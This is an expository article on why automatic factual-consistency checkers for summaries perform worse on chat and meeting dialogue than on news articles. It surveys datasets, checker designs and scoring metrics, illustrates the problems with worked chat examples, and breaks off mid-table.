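# Why factuality checking is harder for dialogue summaries than for news summaries

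## What factuality checking is and how checkers are scored

Factuality checking is the task of deciding whether a source text supports everything in a summary of it. Interest in the task grew with automatic summarization. Early summarizers were mostly extractive, meaning they copied sentences from the source, and copied sentences seldom misreport it. Abstractive summarizers write new sentences, which contain errors more often. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which up to 30% of abstractive summaries contained factual errors. A person can find such errors by comparing the two texts, but that takes time, so researchers have built checkers that automatically score or label a summary for agreement with its source. Most of that work used news articles. Several groups have since run the same checkers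 on summaries of chats, interviews and meetings, and many report worse results.

### Consistency and truth

A summary is factually consistent with its source (also called "faithful" in many papers) when every statement in it appears in the source or follows from it. Kryściński and colleagues distinguish this task from fact checking, which tests a claim against all available knowledge. A consistency check uses only the source, which may be wrong. A summary that repeats a newspaper's mistake is therefore consistent, and correcting the mistake would make it inconsistent.

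The reverse case, a true statement that the source doesn't support, is more common. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a news summary about a woman who fell from Peveril Point. If the name is replaced with "a cliff", the sentence is still true, because Peveril Point is a cliff. But a reader can't infer that from the article alone, so the new sentence is inconsistent with it.

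Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, argued that a summary may draw on background knowledge as long as the result is true. In their data, however, more than 90% of the material that summarizers had added from outside the article was false. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, cite that finding as a reason to count all unsupported material as inconsistent, and most later work does the same. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, point out that there is no standard for whether an inference or an implicature (something a speaker conveys without saying it) counts as support, so the annotators of each dataset decide for themselves. Goyal and Durrett thought the summarizers of the time rarely produced such cases from news.

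Maynez and colleagues also supplied the usual division of errors into intrinsic and extrinsic. An intrinsic error combines material from the source wrongly, while an extrinsic error adds material that the source does not contain. One of their articles reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Sadiq Khan. One summarizer called the winner "Nigel Goldsmith", an extrinsic error because that first name does not appear in the article. Another produced "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", an intrinsic error because the article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor but does not describe him as having held it.

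Chats produce the same thing on a smaller scale. In an example from *DialSummEval* (Gao and Wan, 2022), Ola writes that she is running late and should be free by 8, and Kurt answers "call me", but the summary has Kurt calling Ola. A crude search for summary words that are missing from the source would catch "Nigel" but not the reversed phone call, because Kurt, Ola and the call all appear in the chat.

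A statement can contain either class of error and still be true. Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them. If a journalist writes "President Obama" in the summary, the statement is true but counts as an intrinsic error under their definition.

### The datasets

Two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, dominate the field. Both pair each article with a human-written reference summary. CNN/DailyMail has about 311,000 articles, and its reference summaries are editors' bullet-point highlights. XSum has 226,711 BBC articles, and it uses each article's opening sentence as the reference summary and the rest as the source.

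XSum's reference summaries can contain facts missing from the articles, because journalists put facts in the opening sentence that they do not repeat later. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, found that removing this sentence often removed first names from the article, and they restored it before collecting human judgments. All three of Maynez and colleagues' annotators marked unsupported material in 76.9% of the XSum reference summaries they read. A reference summary is therefore not guaranteed to be consistent with its article, which matters for any experiment that treats it as the correct answer.

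The two collections also differ in how far a summary departs from its source. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) found that 12% of the words in CNN/DailyMail reference summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 39% for XSum. Summarizers trained on the two collections make different mistakes. When Goyal and Durrett labeled errors by hand, 60% of those on XSum were extrinsic. On CNN/DailyMail, only 14% of the summaries contained an error, and most of the errors were intrinsic. Any comparison between dialogue and news therefore depends on which collection is used to represent news.

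The most common dialogue collection is SAMSum, which has a little over 16,000 short chats and a human-written summary of each. *A Survey on Dialogue Summarization* (Feng, Feng and Qin, 2021) lists it among the major datasets, along with DialogSum (spoken conversations), QMSum (meetings, where each summary answers a query about part of the meeting) and MediaSum (interviews). The MediaSum interviews come from the broadcasters NPR and CNN, so much of that collection is conversation about the news. MeetingBank, which appeared after the survey, has transcripts of US city council meetings with summaries from the official minutes.

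### How the checkers work

Entailment checkers come from natural language inference, a task in which a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The standard training set is MNLI, whose sentences come from ten genres, including telephone conversations. Such a classifier can be used to check a summary by treating the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. Kryściński and colleagues tried this in 2019 with BERT, a language model from Google that they had trained on MNLI, and it scored 51.5% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

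They responded by making new training data from sentences in CNN/DailyMail articles. To create inconsistent examples, they altered sentences by rule, swapping one name, number or pronoun for another, or adding or removing a "not". For consistent examples, they kept the sentence unchanged or paraphrased it by machine translation into another language and back. They then trained BERT to tell the two apart on 1,003,355 such examples. The resulting checker, FactCC, compares one summary sentence with the whole article, and it scored 74.2% on the same test. Its weakness is that the rules create unrealistic errors, since real summarizers do not swap names at random. Goyal and Durrett found in 2021 that checkers trained on artificial errors did poorly on the errors that summarizers make.

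Laban and colleagues took the other route and kept the ordinary classifier but changed its input. Training pairs for inference consist of single sentences, so they split both texts into sentences and ran every pair. Their worked example has four source sentences and three summary sentences, the third of which is wrong. The entailment probabilities are these:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
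|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest in column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simple version of their checker, SummaC, averages the highest value from each of the three columns, which gives 0.67. Without the bad sentence, the score would be 0.985. When the same classifier compared the whole article with the whole summary, it put the probability of entailment at 0.91 and missed the error. A second version replaces the maximum with a small layer that uses all the values in a column and was trained on 10,000 of the FactCC examples. The underlying classifier was trained on MNLI and VitaminC, a set of closely matched contrasting pairs.

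A checker that compares a summary sentence with one source sentence at a time can miss its support when the summary sentence combines information from two source sentences, because neither entails it alone. Laban and colleagues tried blocks of two source sentences and got almost the same results on news as with single sentences, but a conversation may spread the support for one statement over several turns.

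DAE, described in Goyal and Durrett's *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020), checks units smaller than sentences. A parser breaks the summary into dependency arcs, the grammatical links between pairs of words such as a verb and its subject, and a classifier estimates whether the source entails each arc. The summary's score is the average over its arcs. The arc scores also show which parts of a summary are unsupported. In one of Goyal and Durrett's later examples, the source supports the link between "seven" and "games" but not the one between "arrested" and "games". The original training data came from automatic paraphrases. Arcs in a good paraphrase were labeled as entailed, and new arcs in a paraphrasing model's worst output were labeled as not entailed. These labels agreed with hand labels 82% of the time. In their 2021 paper, Goyal and Durrett retrained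 the model on news summaries and adopted a stricter rule, under which a summary fails if any arc is unsupported.

Question-answering checkers are based on the idea that a consistent summary and its source should give the same answers to the same questions. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the source is "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." and the summary is "The Knicks beat the Bucks." A question-answering checker picks a phrase from the summary, "the Bucks", and generates a question it answers, "Who did the Knicks beat?" A second model answers the question from the source, "the Rockets". The two answers barely overlap, so the score is low. An entailment checker also scores the summary low, because it gives neither source sentence a probability above 0.08 of supporting it.

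FEQA follows this pattern for every name and noun phrase in the summary and averages the word overlap between the expected answers and those from the source. It answers the questions with ready-made reading-comprehension models. QAGS, a similar checker from Wang and colleagues, generates questions with a model trained on questions about CNN articles and answers them with one trained on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. In an example using a rugby report, QAGS answers "Who scored their first try of the season?" with Joel Moon from the article and Kevin Sinfield from the summary.

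*QuestEval* (2021) also generates questions from the source and answers them from the summary. It uses T5, a Google text-generation model, trained on SQuAD. According to *QFS-Composer* (2026), these source questions measure whether the summary contains the important content, and a weighting component makes questions about that content count for more. This helps in judging a summary as a whole, but Fabbri and colleagues object that it mixes consistency with coverage. A short summary can lose points for what it omits even when everything in it is correct.

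QAFactEval was developed by testing each part of this pipeline. The choice of phrases to ask about mattered most. The average score on news benchmarks was 66.4% with named entities only and 77.5% with all noun phrases, probably because a summary contains about three named entities but more than ten noun phrases. Recognizing unanswerable questions also mattered, because it helps catch intrinsic errors. A reading-comprehension model forced to answer will return the most likely phrase in the source. If the summary has put a real phrase from the source in the wrong place, the model may return that same phrase, and the answers will match. QAFactEval therefore scores a question zero when the answering model labels it unanswerable from the source. The question generator was trained on a dataset derived from SQuAD, and the component that compares answers was trained on 40,000 human judgments of question-answering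 output.

Likelihood checkers do without questions and labels. A language model that has the source as input assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the summary, and the checker combines those probabilities. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, did this with BART, a text-generation model from Facebook. Their general formula allows a weight for each token, but equal weights worked as well as anything else they tried. In the length-averaged form in *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022), with $x$ for the source, the score of a summary $y$ of $m$ tokens is

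$$\text{BARTScore} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \theta)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the summary before token $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so a score closer to zero means a likelier summary. Take a ten-token summary in which nine tokens have probability 0.9 and one, a wrong name, has 0.01. Its score is −0.56, against −0.11 if all ten had 0.9. In a summary of twenty tokens with the same single error the score is −0.33. Averaging dilutes the mistake. The version in common use as a consistency checker learned to summarize on CNN/DailyMail before anyone scored a summary with it.

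A language model can give a summary a high likelihood for reasons other than consistency. In 2022, Tam and colleagues tested 23 language models on pairs of one consistent and one inconsistent summary. BLOOM, the largest open model tested, scored the consistent summary higher 72.4% of the time on XSum, but only 9.6% of the time when the inconsistent summary was copied verbatim from the article. Both figures already correct for length and for how probable the summary would be without any source.

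LLM judges are the newest family of checkers, and they don't have to be trained on labeled summaries. The user gives a model the source and the summary, or one sentence of it, asks whether the source supports it, and takes the reply as the verdict. The prompt in *Benchmarking Llama2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT for Factuality, Toxicity, Bias and Propensity* (2024) contained a sample article with a claim and its correct label, then a new article and claim for the model to label in one word. The claims were altered news sentences from FactCC. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that test, but prompts are still much the same. Some ask instead for a score from 1 to 5, or for reasoning before the verdict.

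Training on news is a common explanation for weak results on dialogue, but it fits some checkers better than others. It fits FactCC and the usual version of BARTScore well. It fits question-answering checkers less well, since most of them were trained on Wikipedia, and it hardly fits an LLM judge, whose training text also includes forums and transcripts. Still, news is used at a later stage for almost every checker. Fabbri and colleagues chose QAFactEval's components by their scores on news summaries, and all six datasets in Laban and colleagues' benchmark consist of news.

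### Two ways of scoring a checker

Researchers score a checker by comparing its output with human judgments, which are noisy. Kryściński and colleagues tried crowd workers, found their labels too unreliable, and labeled the test data themselves. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and got 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.34 on XSum.

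Where people have given ratings, for example from 1 to 5, the usual measure is correlation. Pearson's coefficient measures how close two sets of scores come to a straight line. Spearman's and Kendall's use only the order. What goes into the coefficient matters more than which one a paper picks. Suppose that $J$ summarizers each summarize the same $N$ texts, and let $s_{ij}$ be summarizer $j$'s summary of text $i$, $m$ the checker's score, $h$ the human rating and $R$ the coefficient. Gao and Wan define system-level correlation as

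$$R_{\text{sys}} = R\left(\left[\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i m(s_{i1}),\dots,\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i m(s_{iJ})\right],\left[\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i h(s_{i1}),\dots,\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i h(s_{iJ})\right]\right)$$

and summary-level correlation as

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i R\big([m(s_{i1}),\dots,m(s_{iJ})],[h(s_{i1}),\dots,h(s_{iJ})]\big)$$

The system-level figure comes from averaging each summarizer's scores over all texts and then correlating the averages. For the summary-level figure, one correlates the scores within each text and then averages the correlations. An invented case with two texts and three summarizers shows how far apart they can be:

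| | Summarizer A | Summarizer B | Summarizer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating, text 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Human rating, text 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Human average | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Checker score, text 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Checker score, text 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Checker average | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The averages match exactly, so the system-level correlation is 1. Within each text the Pearson correlation is −0.5, so the summary-level correlation is also −0.5. This checker would always pick the best summarizer, but it would tend to mislead someone deciding which summary of a particular text to trust. A system-level correlation also depends on few data points. Gao and Wan had people rate 1,400 summaries of chats, but these came from 14 sources, so each system-level correlation is computed from 14 pairs of numbers.

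Wang and colleagues also report "summary-level" correlations, but they had one summarizer per dataset, so they calculated the correlation across articles, without ranking competing summaries of the same article. Their numbers are therefore not directly comparable with Gao and Wan's.

Where the human judgment is a plain yes or no, accuracy seems the natural measure, and it misleads whenever errors are rare. Take 100 summary sentences of which 15 are wrong. A checker that passes everything is right 85 times, for an accuracy of 85%, and has caught nothing. Balanced accuracy averages the share of consistent items the checker passes and the share of inconsistent items it catches:

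$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Here $TP$ counts consistent items the checker passes, $FN$ consistent items it rejects, $TN$ inconsistent items it catches and $FP$ inconsistent items it lets through. The checker that passes everything scores 50%, the average of 100% and 0%, which is the same as chance. A second checker catches 9 of the 15 inconsistent sentences and passes 68 of the 85 consistent ones. Its accuracy is lower, at 77%, but its balanced accuracy is 70%, the average of 60% and 80%.

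The 85-to-15 split is realistic, since the FactCC test set has the same one. Across the six news datasets in Laban and colleagues' benchmark, the share of consistent summaries ranges from 6.6% to 90.6%. Without balancing, a checker's score would mostly reflect the mix of consistent and inconsistent summaries. However, balanced accuracy doesn't measure how often an alarm is right. The second checker raises 26 alarms, and 17 of them are false.

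On the news benchmark, SummaC averaged 74.4% in 2021, and Fabbri and colleagues reported 77.8% for QAFactEval later that year, after correcting the labels in one of the six datasets. Those checkers' results on dialogue look poor by comparison, though their news scores are also some way from perfect.

Most checkers output a number, but balanced accuracy is calculated from yes-or-no judgments, so someone has to choose a cut-off. Laban and colleagues chose a separate one for each dataset, using labeled examples from that dataset that they kept out of the test. The published figures therefore reflect cut-offs tuned on the same kind of text, an advantage that is lost when a cut-off chosen for news articles is used on chats. Laban and colleagues also report ROC-AUC, which doesn't require a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen consistent summary scores higher than a randomly chosen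 inconsistent one.

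## How conversation differs from news as evidence for a summary

Journalists write for readers who don't yet know about the event, so a news sentence usually names its subject, uses the third person and makes sense on its own. People in a conversation address each other and leave out what the other already knows. In one SAMSum chat, Laura wants a new printer, Jamie points out that she could buy a second-hand one, and she replies only "could be". Without the earlier messages, a reader couldn't tell what this turn (one speaker's uninterrupted contribution) supports.

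Papers on dialogue summarization often base their arguments on lists of such differences. Feng and colleagues mention several participants, drifting topics and frequent references back. Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024), in *TOFUEVAL*, point to colloquial language and the mix of questions, answers and opinions, and expect errors to be more common and harder to find. These arguments rest on how the texts look. Researchers have counted some of the features, often in research on chatbots rather than summaries, but have seldom measured how any single one affects a checker.

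### The first studies of conversation entailment

Zhang and Chai (2009) described the difficulty long before neural summarizers, in *What do We Know about Conversation Participants*. Their task, conversation entailment, is to decide whether a piece of conversation entails a hypothesis about one of its participants. If the hypothesis is a summary sentence, this is a consistency check. For example, if A asks where B was born and B answers "Up in Person Country", it follows that B was born there, but not that B lives there.

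In one study, 15 volunteers wrote 1,096 hypotheses about the speakers in 50 conversations from Switchboard, a collection of transcribed telephone calls. Roughly half the hypotheses were false, and these had to share most of their words with the transcript so that vocabulary alone would not reveal them. Four other people then judged each hypothesis, and all four agreed on only 586, or 53%.

Some of the disagreement came from ambiguous transcripts. One speaker says "Margaret Thatcher was prime minister, uh, uh, in India" and goes on to say that many women are heads of state. "In India" may close the first clause or open the next, and the transcript has no reliable full stop to show which. Other disagreements came from implicature. One speaker mentions that a friend had made buffalo chili about a week before they went to see a film. Some annotators inferred that the speaker ate some, since mentioning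 the chili would be odd otherwise, while others relied only on what was said. Such cases caused disagreement here, though Goyal and Durrett could largely set them aside for news.

Zhang and Chai's program broke the conversation $D$ and the hypothesis into small clauses, such as a verb with its subject, and multiplied the probabilities that the conversation supports each of the hypothesis's clauses $h_1,\dots,h_n$:

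$$P(D \models H) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(D \models h_j)$$

The program accepted a hypothesis if the product passed 0.5, so one unsupported clause is enough to reject the whole hypothesis, whereas SummaC's average lets good sentences make up for a bad one. The program had learned from written text, and on 800 written pairs from a public competition it was right 60.6% of the time, close to the median entrant's 61.8%. On 291 of the conversation examples, a version adapted to speech scored 53.6%, less than the 56.4% it would have scored by answering "entailed" every time. The program accepted only 29.3% of the hypotheses that did follow, so as a checker it would have raised many false alarms.

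In one example, B asks whether A has seen the film *Sleeping with the Enemy*. A hasn't, but has heard that it is great, and B answers, "You have to go see that one." The hypothesis to check is that B suggests that A watch the film. "You" means A, and "that one" means the film B named two turns earlier. "Suggests" is harder to check because B uses no word with that meaning. The verb describes what B does by speaking, which linguists call a dialogue act. Summaries of conversations contain many such verbs, including "offer", "refuse", "agree" and "remind".

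When Zhang and Chai added the speaker, the order of turns and the dialogue act of each turn to the clauses, accuracy rose to 67.7%. The earlier version had identified none of the true hypotheses about what a speaker intended. However, people had labeled the dialogue acts by hand, and the program was given the correct matches between words. On 584 new examples with automatic matching, *Towards Conversation Entailment* (Zhang and Chai, 2010) reported a smaller gain, from 53.9% to 58.7%. At the inference step, the added structure made no difference for plain facts about the speakers, which a turn usually states directly.

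That last result is a useful check on the general argument because about half of their hypotheses were plain facts. The program had trained on written pairs, so some of the seven-point drop from written text to conversation may be ordinary domain shift, the loss of performance on a kind of text missing from a model's training, rather than an effect of conversation itself. Newer checkers use neural classifiers and LLM judges, which need no hand-built clauses. But SummaC's classifier also learned from isolated pairs of sentences, none of which required joining one speaker's words to another's.

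### Speakers, pronouns and references

In a chat, often only the speaker label shows who a sentence is about. *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization* (Zhu, Qi and Lau, 2023) illustrates errors with a chat between Lucas, who is at an airport, and Vanessa, who is having trouble with her flight. Lucas opens with "Where r u? I'm waiting at the airport." The summary "Vanessa is waiting at the airport" is a speaker misattribution, which credits one participant's words or acts to another. An ordinary sentence splitter cuts Lucas's turn at the question mark, so his name stays with the question and is missing from "I'm waiting at the airport." That sentence then supports "Vanessa is waiting at the airport" about as well as "Lucas is waiting at the airport." Repeating the label on every sentence would fix this case, but this step isn't needed in a tool written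 for news.

In *He Said, She Said*, Bertsch, Neubig and Gormley (2022) had annotators rewrite 833 SAMSum chats, turn by turn, as third-person reports. The annotators had to resolve an average of 0.9 first- or second-person pronouns per turn. "I" is easy to resolve from the speaker label, and "you" is nearly as easy in a chat between two people, but "we" is harder. In one example, a speaker who needs to talk to her husband adds "We might have other plans", where "we" includes someone who isn't in the chat. When the annotators could not tell who belonged to the group, they wrote "Laura and others".

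Bertsch and colleagues trained models to rewrite chat messages in the third person, and one model was given each message without the rest of the chat. When Hannah opened a conversation by asking whether "you" have Betty's number, it wrote "Hannah asks John if he has Betty's number." Hannah was writing to Amanda, who had not yet said anything, so a reader would need the later messages to know who "you" was. In a blind comparison on 22 conversations, two annotators preferred a model given the whole chat over the single-message model 86% of the time. A classifier that compares one turn with one summary sentence also lacks the rest of the chat.

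The same dependence affects words like "it" and "that one". Coreference is the link between such an expression and what it refers to. Vanessa ends the airport chat with "I'll book it now", where "it" is the 9:45 p.m. flight to New York that Lucas just mentioned. A checker needs both turns to support a summary sentence in which Vanessa books the New York flight.

Chen and Yang (2020), in *Multi-View Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Conversational Structure for Abstractive Dialogue Summarization*, sampled 100 SAMSum chats and marked what made each one hard to summarize. The most common difficulty was coreference, or tracking which words refer to the same person or thing (33% of chats), followed by changes of role, as when the person asking questions starts answering them (30%). Their summarizer also did worse on chats with coreference difficulties, where its word-pair overlap with the reference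 summary was 0.206, compared with 0.384 in the 24% of chats with no marked difficulty. Coreference alone cannot explain this gap, because the easy chats were usually shorter or simpler in structure. The scores also measure the summarizer's wording, not a factuality checker's performance.

In *Coreference-Aware Dialogue Summarization*, Liu, Shi and Chen (2021) gave their summarizers coreference links, and the resulting models were better at attributing actions to the right people. According to Feng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues had to correct the links because the tool that produced them was built for documents and got some references in chats wrong.

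Summarizers misread pronouns in news too. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, the speaker meant that a planned replacement fleet was over budget and overdue, but the summarizer applied this to the current fleet. A careless reader of a written report could make the same mistake. In news, however, pronouns seem to cause sentence-level checkers little trouble. Laban and colleagues saw almost no gain from using blocks of two source sentences, which would be surprising if much of the evidence lay in the preceding sentence.

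Pronouns can also lead a checker to score a summary too high. Zhu and colleagues found that models summarizing meetings tended to copy large chunks of the transcript, including pronouns whose referents they left out. A checker that measures word overlap with the transcript gives a copied "they" a high score, even though a reader of the summary cannot tell who "they" are.

### Omitted words and answers to questions

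In Gao and Wan's example chat about a youth group, Kirsten tells Alex not to be late on Friday. He asks "What time?" and she replies "7 pm." Both turns show ellipsis, in which speakers leave out words that earlier turns supply. The summary sentence "The youth group meets on Friday at 7 pm" therefore draws on three turns. Kirsten's first turn contains the group and the day, her second contains the hour, and Alex's question connects them. None of the three entails the sentence on its own. A news article more often gives the day and the hour in one clause.

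In *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Modelling with Utterance ReWriter*, Su, Shen and colleagues (2019) examined 2,000 Chinese conversations from social media. They found omitted information in 52.4% of turns and coreference in 33.5%. Only 29.7% had neither, so about 16% had both. In one of their examples, a person asks a chatbot for its favorite film, hears that it is *Titanic*, and asks "Why?" Annotators of *RiSAWOZ* (2020), a collection of Chinese conversations in which users carry out tasks, found lower rates, with ellipsis in 30.5% of the users' turns and coreference in 26.3%. Chinese speakers drop subjects and objects freely, as Su and colleagues point out, so English chats probably contain less ellipsis.

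A checker could first restore the missing words, but this step also produces errors. In 2019, Su and colleagues' best model exactly matched the human version for 56% of the turns that needed rewriting. GPT-4, a much stronger model from 2023, still made mistakes in examples from *Incomplete Utterance Rewriting with Editing Operation Guidance and Utterance Augmentation* (2025). In one, a user first wants an expensive Welsh restaurant and then asks for Korean food, and GPT-4 rewrote the second request as one for an expensive restaurant. In another, the user wanted the phone number of a restaurant called Nirala, and GPT-4 changed this to the number of a moderately priced Indian restaurant. These examples were included because the paper's own method got them right, so they show that such mistakes occur but not how often GPT-4 or later models make them.

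Question-answering checkers rely on a model that answers questions about the source text, and *Molweni* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measured how well such a model does this on conversation. The dataset has 30,066 questions about 10,000 group chats in which people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. A version of BERT that did well on SQuAD 2.0, the Wikipedia questions used to train QAGS's answering model, scored 67.7% on the chats, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. That was over 20 points below its SQuAD result. Li and colleagues had trained the model on their own chats, so a lack of suitable training data does not explain the drop. Humans reached only 80.2%, which suggests that some of the difficulty lies in the material, including much technical jargon. Current language models read far better than the BERT of 2020, but FEQA and QAGS depend on answering models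 of about that age.

Li and colleagues also marked how the turns connect. Of these links, 20.1% were answers to questions and 24.0% were requests for clarification. Adjacent sentences in prose are normally related, but in these group chats an answer may come several turns after its question, with someone else's problem in between. Li and colleagues add that most links in two-person conversations join neighboring turns. SAMSum, the collection researchers use most, averages 2.4 participants per chat, so this difficulty should be greater in group chats and meetings than in SAMSum.

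### Offers, refusals and changes of plan

In the SAMSum chat that Chen and Yang use as their main example, James misses Hannah and hopes to see her tonight, but she has to get up early. He proposes tomorrow, and she has plans. He then proposes Saturday, she is free, and he offers to pick her up at 8. She replies, "Sounds good". The human summary reports only the Saturday proposal as an agreement.

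A reporter covering a negotiation normally states the outcome, but someone reading a chat has to work it out by following each proposal to its reply. The simple version of SummaC cannot do that, because it keeps only the best match for each summary sentence. Suppose Hannah had first written that tomorrow was fine and had canceled two turns later. A summary saying that they meet tomorrow would score high because of the first message, and the cancellation could not lower that score. The same problem can occur in news when a running report on a disaster gives a first count of the injured and corrects it further down.

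This argument is based on how the checker calculates its scores, and the counts only partly support it. Chen and Yang marked negations or rhetorical questions as a difficulty in 20 of their 100 chats. In the Ubuntu chats, only 1.2% of links between turns were corrections. That figure understates how common reversals are in general, because a refusal in reply to a question counts as an answer and people looking for technical help have fewer plans to change than James.

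### Facts spread over several turns

Zhang and Chai's 2010 paper opens with a woman describing her independent mother, who still has her own little house and drives her own car. The listener says "Yeah," and the woman finishes, "at age eighty-three." The mother is eighty-three, but a classifier that takes one utterance at a time gets the age only in a fragment labeled with the daughter as speaker. If it favors either reading, it favors the false one, that the daughter is eighty-three. Giving it two sentences at a time wouldn't help, because the only sentence next to the age is "Yeah."

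A SAMSum chat has about 11 turns and its reference summary about 23 words, so each summary sentence has to draw on several turns. Longer conversations make this harder, and Chen and Yang's summarizer scored lower as the number of turns and participants grew. XSum's one-sentence summaries condense even more, so some news data also has scattered evidence, but news articles seldom have one speaker interrupting another mid-sentence. Meeting transcripts can also be too long for a checker to process at once.

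A summarizer that merges turns can also change their order. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an AI assistant for fun shows, receives a suggestion on Netflix, and only then mentions having Peacock, a rival service. In the summary, the user asks for shows on Peacock from the start, so the assistant appears to have ignored the request. Every fact in that summary sentence occurs somewhere in the chat, and a checker that scores sentence pairs separately doesn't track their order.

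### Slang, emoticons and jokes

Chat spelling such as "cos" and "r u" is the most visible difference from news and perhaps the least serious. Chen and Yang marked informal language as a difficulty in 25% of their chats. Emoji appear only about once every ten turns in Bertsch and colleagues' data, but they can carry content. Laura's message about the printer ends in ":/", and the annotators rewrote it as "Laura is frustrated that she needs a new printer." The two punctuation marks are the only evidence of her frustration, so a checker that discards them will label "frustrated" an extrinsic error.

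Jokes are harder for a checker to handle. In one of the Ubuntu chats, a user asks how to find the address of a USB device, and the first reply is "try taking it out to dinner". A checker's answering model, asked how to find the address, can return those words because they appear where an answer would and are phrased like one. The counts above do not cover irony, so we can only guess how much trouble it causes. Columnists joke too, but neither CNN/DailyMail nor XSum consists mainly of columns.

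### From first-person talk to third-person report

Every summary of a conversation changes the point of view. Speakers say "I" and "you", and the summarizer reports what they said from outside the conversation. Ramnath and colleagues call this the shift in narration viewpoint and argue that earlier lists of errors, carried over from news, have no category for the mistakes it causes. Bertsch and colleagues had previously divided the shift into four operations: resolving pronouns, changing grammar, making the language formal, and putting emotions into words.

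One study tested whether rewriting chats in the third person helps a summarizer that was trained on CNN/DailyMail and works by picking out sentences. Its word overlap with the reference summaries rose from 35.0 on the original chats to 37.1 on the rewritten ones. When the same kind of summarizer was trained on chats, the gain from rewriting was larger, from 32.2 to 39.6. Some of the gain is expected because third-person sentences share more words with a third-person summary whatever their content, and the test concerns choosing sentences rather than checking them. In a sample of 100 chats, the rewriting also put five unsupported statements into the summaries. A checker that rewrote a chat first would use any such errors as evidence.

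The most common danger is what Ramnath and colleagues call viewpoint distortion, where a summary presents something a speaker said as fact. In their example, an AI assistant tells a user that it is looking up a recipe. They consider the summary "The assistant began looking up a recipe" unsupported, because the conversation shows only that the assistant said so. They concede that this error is subjective, acceptable in casual chat but a problem when a bank's agent is talking to a client, and they note that Gao and Wan do not count it in their data. LLM judges vary widely in how well they detect it, with GPT-5 at 78% balanced accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 57%.

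Summaries can also state a speaker's opinion as fact, which most readers would recognize as an error. One summary in Tang and colleagues' data states that airlines "have forfeited the right to self-regulate", which was the opinion of one speaker, Trippler. Another reports that a judge has allowed thousands of failing students to graduate, although that was only a possible effect of the ruling. Zhang and Chai distinguished belief from fact differently from Ramnath and colleagues. They treated what people said about the world as belief, which made up 34.0% of the hypotheses in their first experiments, but took people's statements about themselves as fact. Under that rule, the assistant's statement that it was looking up a recipe counts as fact.

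News articles also contain many opinions, mostly in quotations, but the reporter normally writes "Trippler said" into the sentence. A classifier can learn that "Trippler said the airlines had failed" does not entail that they had. In an interview transcript, the attribution is in the speaker label, and once a sentence splitter separates the label from the speaker's words, the opinion reads as a statement of fact. A summary that repeats it then matches the source almost perfectly. Half of Tang and colleagues' transcripts are NPR and CNN interviews, so this problem comes more from the conversational format than from the subject.

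### Two chats worked through two checkers

Ola and Kurt's chat ends with Kurt's reply, "Sure no prob, call me". The first two sentences of the faulty summary, that Ola will be late and that she should be free by 8, are right, but the third and last, "Kurt will call her", is wrong. The reference summary has "Kurt wants her to call him".

In the second chat, from Zhu and colleagues, Lilly asks Marshall whether he wants to go out. He says he can't because "money's low". She offers "my treat", and he answers "I wouldn't let a woman pay for me." The consistent summary is "Lilly offered to treat Marshall and he rejected", while the inconsistent one ends in "accepted".

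For each summary sentence, a sentence-level entailment checker looks for a single message that entails it. The verdicts below come from applying the definition of entailment, not from running a classifier.

| Summary sentence | Consistent? | Closest message | What that message leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurt wants her to call him | Yes | "Sure no prob, call me" | whom Kurt is writing to |
| Kurt will call her | No | "Sure no prob, call me" | whom Kurt is writing to, and whether he will also call |
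| Lilly offered to treat Marshall and he rejected | Yes | "I wouldn't let a woman pay for me" | whether anyone had offered |
| Lilly offered to treat Marshall and he accepted | No | "my treat" | how Marshall replied |

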